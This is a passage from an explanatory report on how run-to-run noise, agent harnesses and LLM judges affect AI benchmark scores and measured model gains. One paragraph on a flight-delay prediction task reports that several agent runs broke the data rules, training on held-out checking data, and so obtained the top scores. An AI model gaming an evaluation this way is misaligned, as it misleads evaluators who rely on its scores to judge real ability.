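Models of similar strength can also differ in how much their scores vary between runs. In *EvoWeb* (2026), agents make a series of changes to 32 web applications and are graded from 0 to 1. Over three runs, the standard deviation (σ) was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The 0.001 gap between Sonnet and Opus is therefore too small to be meaningful, while gaps of 0.05 or more separate the tiers of models. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, since the true value could plausibly be half the estimate or six times as large. The sixfold difference in σ is therefore only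 suggestive, but it is a reason not to use one model's σ for another.

*ReFold* (2026) tests seven ways of managing an agent's conversation history, each run twice on the same 50 tasks at temperature 0. In six of them, the number of tasks passed changed by only one to three between runs, but between 5 and 11 individual tasks switched between pass and fail. In the seventh, which ran closest to the limit on how much text the model can take in, the total rose from 17 to 25 with no change in setup. The second run passed 13 tasks that the first had failed and failed 5 that the first had passed. This gain is 1.9 standard errors by a sign test, just short of significance. With seven pairs of runs, there is about a one in three chance that at least one pair will show a difference this extreme by luck.

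On very long tasks, harnesses have to shorten the conversation to keep going. Both harnesses in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues kept the full conversation, so the study's σ leaves out any variation that shortening adds in a harness such as Stirrup.

### One task, 584 runs

A benchmark average doesn't show how much results vary between runs of the same task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured this variation by running the flight-delay task 584 times. Each agent started with a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and could run up to 40 experiments to improve it. It had 100,000 flights from 2005 for training and 100,000 from 2006 for checking its progress. The score is the program's AUC on another million flights from 2006 that the agent never saw. AUC is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly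 chosen on-time one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The starting program scored 0.7148.

The first 116 runs covered six harnesses on six hosted models, three times each. On four of the six models, the gap between the best and worst harness was about as large as the gap between the best and worst run of a single harness. The next 312 runs covered three harnesses (pi, Hermes and OpenCode) and two small models, with 52 runs of each pairing. The averages of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing (0.0107).

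The last 156 runs replaced one of the small models, GLM-5.3 Flash, with the larger GLM-5.3. The average rose from 0.7380 to 0.7471, a gain of 0.0091. That lead, under one run-to-run standard deviation, is the one that single-run comparisons reversed 28% of the time, and its size depended heavily on the harness:

| Harness | Gain from the larger model | Single-run comparisons the smaller model wins |
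|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.0152 | 15% |
| Hermes | 0.0067 | 33% |
| OpenCode | 0.0055 | 35% |

The gain from the same upgrade was more than twice as large in pi as in either of the other harnesses. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose which harnesses to compare after seeing the data, so they treat this pattern as exploratory. They estimate that detecting the average gain takes about 21 runs of each model, and that detecting a difference between two harnesses on the same model takes 39 to 113 runs of each harness.

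The two models ran on consecutive days through a hosted service, so a change in the service could have contributed to the gain. The gain was similar (0.0075) in an earlier set of runs in which the two models overlapped in time, which makes that explanation unlikely.

A few runs that broke the rules took the top scores. Of the small models' 312 runs, five trained their programs on the 2006 flights, which were meant only for checking progress, and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. Five others broke a different data rule. The best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695.

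Much of the improvement was also specific to one year. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the finished programs and tested them on a million flights from 2007. The average gain over the starting program fell by about two-thirds, from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and 33 of the 446 programs that followed the rules did worse than the starting program. The larger model cost about 15 times as much at list prices, and its advantage shrank to 0.0027. The extra benefit of using it in pi was no longer distinguishable from chance.

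These results come from one prediction task and a handful of open-weight models. The data include each flight's actual departure time, which a real forecast would not have. Comparisons between runs are still fair, but the scores are weak evidence of how well anyone could predict delays. A gain of one standard deviation on this task could be much larger or smaller on another.

### Long texts and research reports

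When a model writes a long text, even the length can change from run to run. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same writing prompts five times each. They divided the standard deviation of the length by the average length, so that models that write different amounts can be compared. The table shows the results for a story meant to have 100 sections and about 20,000 words.

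| Model | Average length (words) | Spread as a share of the average | Content score from an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45% | 67% |
| Mamba-7B | 1,291 | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 34% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 9% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 2% | 89% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks very stable here, but only because it stopped after about 176 words every time. He et al. call this "pseudo-stability". A small spread is therefore a good sign only if the average is near the target. They also link a wide spread to poor quality, since the most erratic runs mostly stopped early or fell into repetition. This link doesn't always hold, because GPT-4o mini's length varied a lot and its content still scored well.

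He and colleagues then used a decoding method that stops a model from ending its text before the last section. The average length of Qwen2.5-7B's stories rose from 445 words to 15,651, while the content score stayed the same. The relative spread barely changed, from 17% to 14%. They report a 69% reduction in spread, but that is relative to LongWriter-8B, a different model. Most models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the lengths are weak evidence about current releases.

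Research agents add another source of variation because they have to find their material before they write. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 72 published surveys of AI research written by experts. In one version, the model received the papers cited in a survey and only had to sort them into categories. In the other, research agents received just the topic and had to find the papers themselves. *TaxoBench* ran each system three times in both versions.

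When the models were given the papers, the standard deviation of a standard score for agreement with the experts' categories never exceeded 2.1 points. Results varied more when the models had to search for papers themselves. OpenAI's research agent, built on its o3 model, found 17.8% of the experts' papers on average, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Google's Gemini agent averaged 14.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. On those figures, comparing one run of each would put Gemini ahead about 17% of the time. ByteDance's Doubao agent averaged 3.0%, so chance variation could not plausibly bring it level with either.

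The headline scores in the same paper deserve caution because, for all seven agents, they are higher than the average of the repeated runs. For example, o3's headline score is 20.9%, which is 3.2 points above its three-run average. If each headline score were equally likely to be above or below average, all seven would be above average less than 1% of the time. Picking good runs for the headline or a change in the search tools between runs could explain this pattern.

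### Which part of a score varies

Many long-form benchmarks combine several scores into one. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each part of its overall score contributes to the noise. Its benchmark has 16 programming scenarios, each run with a relaxed simulated user and an irritable one, for 32 sessions in total. The overall score is the average of six components. One is the share of sessions that pass a set of automatic checks, and the other five are an LLM judge's ratings of the end result, how well the agent followed instructions, its use of tools, avoidable mistakes, and how pleasant it was to work with.

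Five runs of the open-weight model GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. The automatic checks, just one of the six components, accounted for 60.5% of the variance. Ratings for avoidable mistakes contributed 18.1%, and ratings of the end result contributed 16.2%.

In the five runs, 15 of the 32 sessions passed the checks every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed some runs and failed others. So 97% of sessions passed at least once (pass@5) and 47% passed every time (pass^5). If the attempts are independent, these counts imply that the pass rate on the checks has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points from run to run. The combined score is steadier, mainly because the checks make up only a sixth of it and the judge's ratings change less.

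A steady rating can mean that the judge recognizes good work in sessions that narrowly fail a check, or that it doesn't notice the failure. We can't tell which from repeated runs of one model. Podivilov and colleagues chose GLM-5.1 because it was strong enough to finish many scenarios but inconsistent enough for its results to vary, so the breakdown could be different for a stronger or weaker model.

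A benchmark average can depend heavily on one task whose results vary widely between runs. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours and eight high-end chips to improve published machine-learning models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the published results by 10.4% on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%. The researchers then ran Opus three more times on six of the benchmarks.

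On five of the six, the gains were similar each time. For example, Opus improved the result on a set of Mars image tasks by 44% to 48% in all four runs, mainly by switching to a stronger existing model. On the sixth, a problem about the flow of power through an electricity grid, Opus improved the result by 64%, 65%, 33% and 29%. The two larger gains depended on a less obvious way to set the training objective, which Opus found only in those two runs.

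The main comparison used one of the lucky runs. If Opus had instead improved the grid result by about 31%, its average across all 20 benchmarks would have been roughly 8.7%, below Sonnet's. Sonnet's 39% on the same problem also came from a single run, so it too could have been different on another run. Zhong and colleagues warn against reading the averages as a leaderboard.

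## What happens when the harness changes and the model does not

On the flight-delay task, the same model upgrade raised the score more than twice as much in one harness as in either of the others. If that is typical, the gain between two releases depends partly on which harness the tester picked. To test this, researchers run several models in several harnesses, keep everything else the same, and repeat every combination to see how much of the difference is chance.

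### Splitting a score's variance

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) tested each of five open-weight models with each of five harnesses, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each of the 25 pairs attempted 107 medical tasks three times, for 8,025 attempts in all. The tasks range from calculating risk scores using a patient's record to resolving an insurance denial in a web browser.

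For each kind of task, they break down the average score of model m in harness h on run r as

score(m,h,r) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m,h) + ε(m,h,r)

Here μ is the average score over all runs. The model effect α(m) is the model's average across all harnesses minus μ, and the harness effect β(h) is the harness's average across all models minus μ. The interaction γ(m,h) is what remains of a model-harness pair's average after subtracting μ and both effects, and ε is a run's score minus its pair's average. Because every model runs in every harness equally often, the squares of these four parts, summed over all runs, add up exactly to the total variation, so each part has a clear share of it.

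Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and run-to-run noise for 18%. The shares varied a lot by task. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. On multi-step data workflows, where few attempts succeeded, run-to-run noise accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

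The formula also gives the gain from an old model to a new one in the same harness:

gain(h) = α(new) − α(old) + γ(new,h) − γ(old,h)

When two releases run in the same harness, the harness effect β(h) cancels, so a harness that helps every model equally does not distort the comparison. The interaction between model and harness does not cancel, so the gain can differ from one harness to another, and no single number is the model's gain. If the two releases ran in different harnesses, the measured gain also includes the difference between the two harness effects.

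Two of the models on the patient-history questions show how far apart the answers can be. In the harness ZeroClaw, Gemma4-26B scored 0.49 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.36. In Hermes, Gemma scored 0.57 and GPT-OSS scored 0.68. Switching from Gemma to GPT-OSS therefore loses 0.13 in one harness and gains 0.11 in the other. The average of the two, a loss of 0.01, would suggest that the models are equally good, which is true in neither harness. (Gemma's score in Hermes had a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs, so the size of the second gap is uncertain.)

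### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A much-publicized 2026 gain on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a larger example of the same problem. The benchmark consists of puzzle games that an agent plays move by move. The agent sees a grid of colored cells and a list of legal moves, but it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of moves the agent needs with a human baseline, and an agent scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more moves than the baseline. ARC Prize ranks models on a "semi-private" set of games that it doesn't publish.

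OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the new model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 92.1 points. A note at the bottom of the page says that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the 99.9% with this harness, which it calls the Provider Adapter, and reports 62.7% for Astra in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness.

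| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | missing |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. When OpenAI looked into Sol's low score, it found that the Standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and kept only the past moves and brief notes (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI's setup keeps the reasoning and summarizes the conversation when it grows too long.

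Astra scored 54.9 points higher than Sol on the same harness. The Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by another 37.2 points. Most of the total gain came without any change of harness, so the headline on TNW's article is overstated.

The 92.1-point total splits into 54.9 points for the model and 37.2 for the harness when the model changes first. Moving Sol to the adapter first and then replacing it with Astra could give a different split, but calculating it requires Sol's score with the adapter, which is missing. If the adapter had added the same 37.2 points to Sol, Sol would have scored 45.0%, the model's gain would be 54.9 points in both harnesses, and there would be no interaction.

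The closest available evidence suggests that Sol would have scored less. In OpenAI's tests on ARC-AGI-3's public games, the two settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. If the settings also added 25 points on the semi-private games, Sol would reach 32.8% and Astra's gain in the adapter would be about 67 points. If they instead multiplied the score by 2.9, Sol would reach about 22% and the gain would be about 77 points. Neither estimate is reliable, because Sol did better on the public games even though ARC Prize's testing policy treats them as the harder set.

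The harness also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. In the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on the effort setting. In the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, with the lowest score at the "none" setting. The adapter raised Astra's score by 35.9 points at "max" and 80.5 points at "low". The adapter scores are also too close to the maximum to measure how far Astra's ability exceeds what the benchmark requires.

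### How a harness changes the result

Memory also matters outside puzzle games. Wang and colleagues built a simple harness, MH-Lab, whose functions can be switched off one at a time. When they switched off the function that summarizes old turns in long conversations, Qwen3.6-35B's score on browser tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.05, because the history exceeded the length limit in 67 of 72 attempts.

Another function shows the model a written plan on every turn. Without the plan, GPT-OSS-120B stopped sooner on the browser tasks. Its median attempt fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and its score fell from 0.18 to almost zero. Qwen's score on the same tasks didn't change. Testers would therefore measure different gaps between these models depending on whether their harness includes a plan.

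Some harnesses also hide most tools behind a search function to save space, so the model has to find a tool and then call it through a special command. In MH-Lab, Qwen found the right tool but called it by name instead of using the command, and the harness rejected the call. This happened in 95 of 96 attempts at the clinical calculation tasks. Qwen eventually recovered and scored the same as before, but it used three times as many tokens. GPT-OSS lost points on all four kinds of task.

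On two of the four kinds of task, the harness mainly affected whether the model delivered an answer. The share of attempts with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses for the same model. On the questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06. A low score in such a case reflects unfinished work more than wrong answers, but the average alone doesn't show the difference.

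A run can also end normally and still fail. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a set of workflows that run over several days. It averaged 70.4 out of 100 in OpenCode and 58.7 in DeepAgents, but about 12 in both Codex CLI and Pi CLI, even though at least 99% of attempts in those two ended normally with something to grade. In 40.5% of the Pi attempts, Kimi stated a next step in its reasoning but never took it. Those attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the rest, so this doesn't explain the low score.

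### Large effects and small ones

Some of the best-known evidence for large harness effects comes from software benchmarks. Epoch AI found that changing the harness made a difference of 15 points on SWE-bench Verified for Kimi K2 Thinking and up to 11 points for GPT-5. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a test of longer software tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardized harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth models on the leaderboard when all of them used SEAL.

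Comparisons like these mix results from teams with different budgets and skills, so the paper adds a controlled experiment. The experiment ran three models with similar leaderboard scores twice each on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in three harnesses. The minimal harness could not retry failed commands or shorten the conversation. The improved one could do both, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

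| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Applying the MedicalHarness formula to these averages assigns about 88% of the variance to the harness, 3% to the model and the rest to the interaction between them. The paper also emphasizes that the order of the models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Six is the highest count possible with three models and three harnesses, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because three equally good models would produce 4.5 reversals on average by chance.

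Most of the gaps between the models are small enough to be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100 tasks, or 2.4 points for the average of two runs. The experiment shows that a good harness can improve scores far more than the choice between three similar models, but not that different harnesses favor different models.

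*When Agents Fail* has better evidence that the harness affects scores, from four models in four harnesses with four attempts per task. On 45 bug-fixing tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1% to 30.6% in Codex CLI, but MiniMax won by 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode. The gap in Codex CLI is small enough to be chance on 45 tasks, but the gap in OpenCode is not. On LOCA-Bench, a test of planning over long contexts, MiniMax scored 12.7% in Pi CLI and 87.0% in Codex CLI, where GPT-5.5 scored 76.0%.

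Other tests found that changing the harness had little effect. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR usually runs models in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, or in Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several next steps and other copies choose between them. Critics suspected that models perform better in their developers' own products than in these harnesses, so METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

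Claude Code and Codex did no better than ReAct and Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably slightly worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR suggests that products built for interactive use have less of an advantage when no user is present. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering the absent user more help.

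This test can't rule out a moderate effect. METR calls its versions of the two products rough around the edges. It also used the general GPT-5 model, although OpenAI makes a version specialized for Codex. METR doubts that the specialized version would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be considerable.

The model also mattered more than the harness in the broadest comparison. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. Every model ran both in Terminus-2, a general harness, and in its own developer's harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the best and worst models differed by 45.1 points, and the best and worst harnesses by 8.7. They didn't run any model in a competitor's harness, so the experiment can't detect mismatches like Kimi's.

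### Neighboring releases and distant ones

These results conflict less than they seem to. Shi and colleagues' harness range of 8.7 points is similar to the 9.5 points for Opus 4.5 and to the 8.5 to 13 points that each model gained between the minimal and full harnesses in the three-model experiment. The studies differ mostly in their models. Shi and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while the three-model experiment used models chosen for their similar scores. The ratio of model effect to harness effect therefore depends on how much the models differ in ability.

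*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has data that can test this explanation within a single experiment. The researchers ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, software and other work tasks. For the eight highest-scoring models, the gap between the best and worst harness averaged 6.6 points. Within a single harness, the gap between the best and worst of these models averaged 6.7 points, so harness and model mattered about equally. The other two, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, are smaller models that the researchers ran on their own machines. Including them widens the gap between models to at least 10.9 points in every harness.

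The same thing happened on the patient-history questions in *MedicalHarness*. Across all five models, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model. Among just the three models in the main comparison, it produced 1.45 times as much.

A harness can therefore outweigh the step between similar models but rarely the distance between very different ones. Harness-Bench includes GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, the same pair of models as the flight-delay experiment, and the larger model's lead depends on the harness:

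| Harness | GLM-5.3's lead over GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|
| Codex | +3.8 points |
| Claude Code | +2.4 |
| OpenCode | +0.8 |
| Hermes | −1.1 |
| OpenClaw | −1.6 |
| Goose | −1.9 |
| Nanobot | −5.4 |

Yao and colleagues ran each combination once. The standard error of each lead could be as high as 2.8 points, so most of these leads could be due to chance. Many releases are compared this way, though, and a tester using Codex would report an improvement where one using Nanobot would report a decline.

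On ARC-AGI-3, harness changes added more points than one model release but fewer than the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, so Sol's 7.8% was a gain of about 7 points. OpenAI's two settings added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games, more than three times as much. From Sol to Astra, the score in the Standard harness rose 54.9 points, compared with the 37.2 points that the adapter added for Astra.

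In the rest of OpenAI's launch table, Astra beat Sol by 1.4 points on DeepSWE, 3.9 on the extended version of FrontierCode and 20.6 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A harness effect of 5 to 15 points could create or erase either of the first two gains, but not the third. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction, similar to one it uses in Codex, to reuse existing code and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it didn't optimize the wording for the test, but its note on the instruction mentions only Astra, so the 3.9-point gain may not come entirely from the model.

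Stronger models seem to depend less on the harness. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores had scores that varied less across the seven harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). The weakest model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. If this pattern holds, an upgrade will look largest in a poor harness, because a poor harness lowers the older model's score more.

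The pattern is much weaker for tasks completed in full. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, and its scores had a standard deviation of only 1.9 points across harnesses. But the share of tasks on which it met every requirement varied by 9.1 points between harnesses. Benchmarks that give no partial credit, such as Terminal-Bench, may therefore be more sensitive to the harness than those that do.

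### One harness for all, or the best for each

An evaluator who wants to compare releases has to choose between two policies.

| Policy | What it measures | Which models it favors | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common harness | How models compare under the same conditions | Those whose training or habits suit the harness | Ability that the harness fails to bring out |
| The best harness for each model | What users can get from each model with good software | Those whose developers have put the most work into a harness | Whether a gain came from the model or the software |

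Epoch AI considers a standard harness good enough for comparing models, but thinks measuring the limits of what AI can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. The main risk of a common harness is under-elicitation, where the test setup fails to bring out an ability the model has. OpenAI argues this happened to Sol, because OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning between steps and ARC Prize's harness removed it. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own programming interface and the standard one that many evaluators use.

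A harness that disadvantages every model equally would still measure gains correctly, but the disadvantage can change between releases. If a developer trains its new model more heavily in its own harness, a shared harness will understate the gain. A shared harness can also overstate it. ARC Prize observed that Astra kept unusually precise notes, in its own shorthand, on the objects, controls and planned moves in each game. Good notes help most in a harness that discards everything else, so part of Astra's 54.9-point gain may reflect a skill that matters less to people who use the model with its reasoning retained.

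ARC Prize defends its Standard harness by arguing that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with minimal help. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex because they match real use. Both positions are reasonable, but ARC Prize's harness tests what a model can do with little support, while OpenAI's settings test what a customer will get.

Using one carefully chosen harness for every model need not lower scores much. Zhang and colleagues calculated how close each of four harnesses came, on average, to the best score any of them achieved with the same model, counting only attempts that ended properly. OpenCode reached 87% to 89% for each of the three models that ran on all six benchmarks, while DeepAgents reached only 61% to 71%. When they chose a harness using results from two of these models and applied it to the third, they picked OpenCode every time. It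 was the best harness for two of the models and 2.7 points behind Codex CLI for the other.

Letting each model use its best harness creates the opposite problem, because the best harness may be software built for the test. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and plan its moves inside the program. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the Standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better score, which accounts for some of the gain.

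The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers harnesses unfair if they were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can turn on. He concedes that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

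Even general products change between releases. When OpenAI launched Astra, it also made Codex faster at operating a computer and added an experimental way for Astra to keep notes when the conversation gets too long. Testing Sol in Codex before the launch against Astra in Codex after it would compare two versions of Codex as well as two models.

Choosing the best harness after seeing the scores inflates the result, just as reporting the best of several runs does. To measure how much of the benefit is real, Yao and colleagues chose a harness for each model on some tasks and scored it on others. Compared with using one harness for all models, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. In *MedicalHarness*, the best harness was clearly ahead of the second best for only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task type.

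For most models, several good harnesses work about equally well, and the main danger is a serious mismatch like Kimi's on ClawMark. A tester can often catch such a mismatch by reading a sample of failed attempts and trying a second harness before publishing the score.

A more complete solution is to test both releases in both harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* recommends this two-by-two design as the minimum, with the same tasks, environment, settings and stopping rules in all four cells. The design needs more runs because it estimates the interaction, which is the difference between the gains measured in the two harnesses. With n runs per cell, the variance of that difference is 4σ²/n, twice that of a single gain. On a 500-task benchmark with σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference between the gains takes three runs per cell, or 12 in total, compared with four in total to detect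 a 5-point gain in one harness.

ARC Prize now plans to report labeled results from both of its harnesses. This makes new releases easier to compare with one another, but measuring Astra's gain over Sol in the Provider Adapter would still require running Sol there on the semi-private games.

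## What happens when the judge changes

A judge grades a model's finished output, so replacing the judge can change the score even when the output stays the same. If a leaderboard adopts a newer judge between two releases, it may report a gain or loss that comes from the judge rather than the models.

No automatic test can determine whether a memo reaches a sensible conclusion, and expert grading is slow and expensive. Most long-form benchmarks therefore use language models as judges, and developers replace those models every few months.

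### Three ways to grade a long text

The most detailed method is a rubric. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built rubrics for Chinese financial research from 3,079 published reports. For an oil and gas producer, one question is what gives the company an advantage over its peers. The yes-or-no checkpoints under that question include whether the report names the peers and gives comparable figures for them. A report that compares the company only with an industry average gets no credit for that part.

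Narrow criteria make grading more consistent. Two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, graded 989 reports against the checkpoints and gave the same answer 85.4% of the time. They would have agreed about half the time by answering at random at their usual rates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.71 for the checkpoints. It fell to a median of 0.16 when the same judges applied ten general rules about faulty arguments, where they had to decide for themselves what counts as, for example, an overstated claim.

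A judge can also give each text a single overall score. This takes little compute, but many texts get the same score. The third method is head-to-head comparison, in which the judge reads two or more texts and picks the best. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) compared overall scores with direct choices, mostly on sets of one good text and three worse ones. GPT-4.1 identified the good text 74.6% of the time when it chose directly and 53.1% of the time when it scored each text separately. Much of the difference comes from ties for the top score, which counted as mistakes.

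The best judge in that test scored only about 75%. Except in mathematical reasoning, the labels for which text was better came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test measures agreement with other models more than with human readers.

Separate scores can also miss the modest improvements that are typical between neighboring releases. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 40 research reports, each with a better, a worse and an equally good version confirmed by human reviewers. When the judge scored every report separately, it detected 6 of the 40 improvements. When it also compared reports directly, it detected 32. Even with direct comparison, it detected only 19 of the 40 deteriorations. The researchers also tuned the threshold for calling a tie on the same reports, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

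### Biases that can look like progress

If a judge makes the same error on both releases, the error cancels when the scores are subtracted. A bias distorts the measured gain only when the releases differ in the trait it rewards. For example, a judge that favors longer responses would distort the gain if the newer model writes more.

In RubricAtlas, a report twice as long as another on the same task scored about 6 points higher with the DeepSeek judge and 4 points higher with GPT-6 Luna. Longer reports may deserve higher scores, since they have room for more of the required analysis. To test whether length alone raises scores, Wang and colleagues padded 30 reports with 40% more text, either irrelevant or repeated, and found no measurable gain. But the experiment could only rule out effects larger than about 3 points, which is close to the 3.1-point gain that the link between length and score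 predicts for that much extra text. They also didn't test on-topic padding, which is harder to spot.

Evidence from shorter texts suggests that length bias has shrunk. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges released up to April 2026 and found almost no correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between two answers (below 0.011 for every judge). *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) instead added harmless filler to answers. Measured length bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for recent MiniMax models, so stronger judges were less biased but still showed some bias.

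A judge can also miss more mistakes in longer texts. Huang and colleagues planted false or harmful statements in texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, generally detected them less well as the texts grew longer, and did worst when the statements were in the middle. A judge with this weakness will overrate a release that writes longer reports with the same rate of errors.

Many judges also favor a text because of its position. To measure this, Norman and colleagues presented every pair of answers in both orders and calculated how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Grading the same pairs again doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when they did so, though both had a position bias of more than 10 points.

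A judge can pass this check on short answers and fail it on long reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest position bias of the 21 judges. In CompareDR, however, it reversed 15.3% of its verdicts when Wu and colleagues swapped the order of the two research reports. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reversed 13.0% and GPT-5.5 reversed 6.3%. In a smaller test, Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed 20 verdicts about readability, each time choosing the report that came first. Grading each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this bias but doubles the cost.

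Judges may also favor models from their own family. GDPval's automated grader, which uses GPT-5, agrees less with human experts when it grades OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier research showing that models often prefer their own answers. RubricAtlas shows little sign of such favoritism. One of its ten agents ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also a judge. The DeepSeek judge scored that agent 9.0 points higher than GPT-6 Luna did, but it also scored agents 8.0 points higher on average, and two unrelated agents 8.9 points higher.

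### The same outputs under a newer judge

To measure what a new judge does to scores, researchers keep the outputs fixed and replace only the judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did this with 348 machine-learning research proposals and three pairs of open-weight judges, each pair an older and a newer version of the same model. They describe a judge's score for a proposal x as

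s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the proposal on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, b is a constant offset, and g converts the total into a final score. A new version of the judge can change w, b or g, and each change requires a different response.

| What changes | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Offset (b) | Scores rise or fall together, and the order stays the same | Adjust the scores |
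| Weights (w) | Some outputs swap places | Grade the old outputs again |
| Conversion (g) | Most outputs get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Each pair mainly showed a different one of these changes. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was much harsher than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient on the strongest third. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each.

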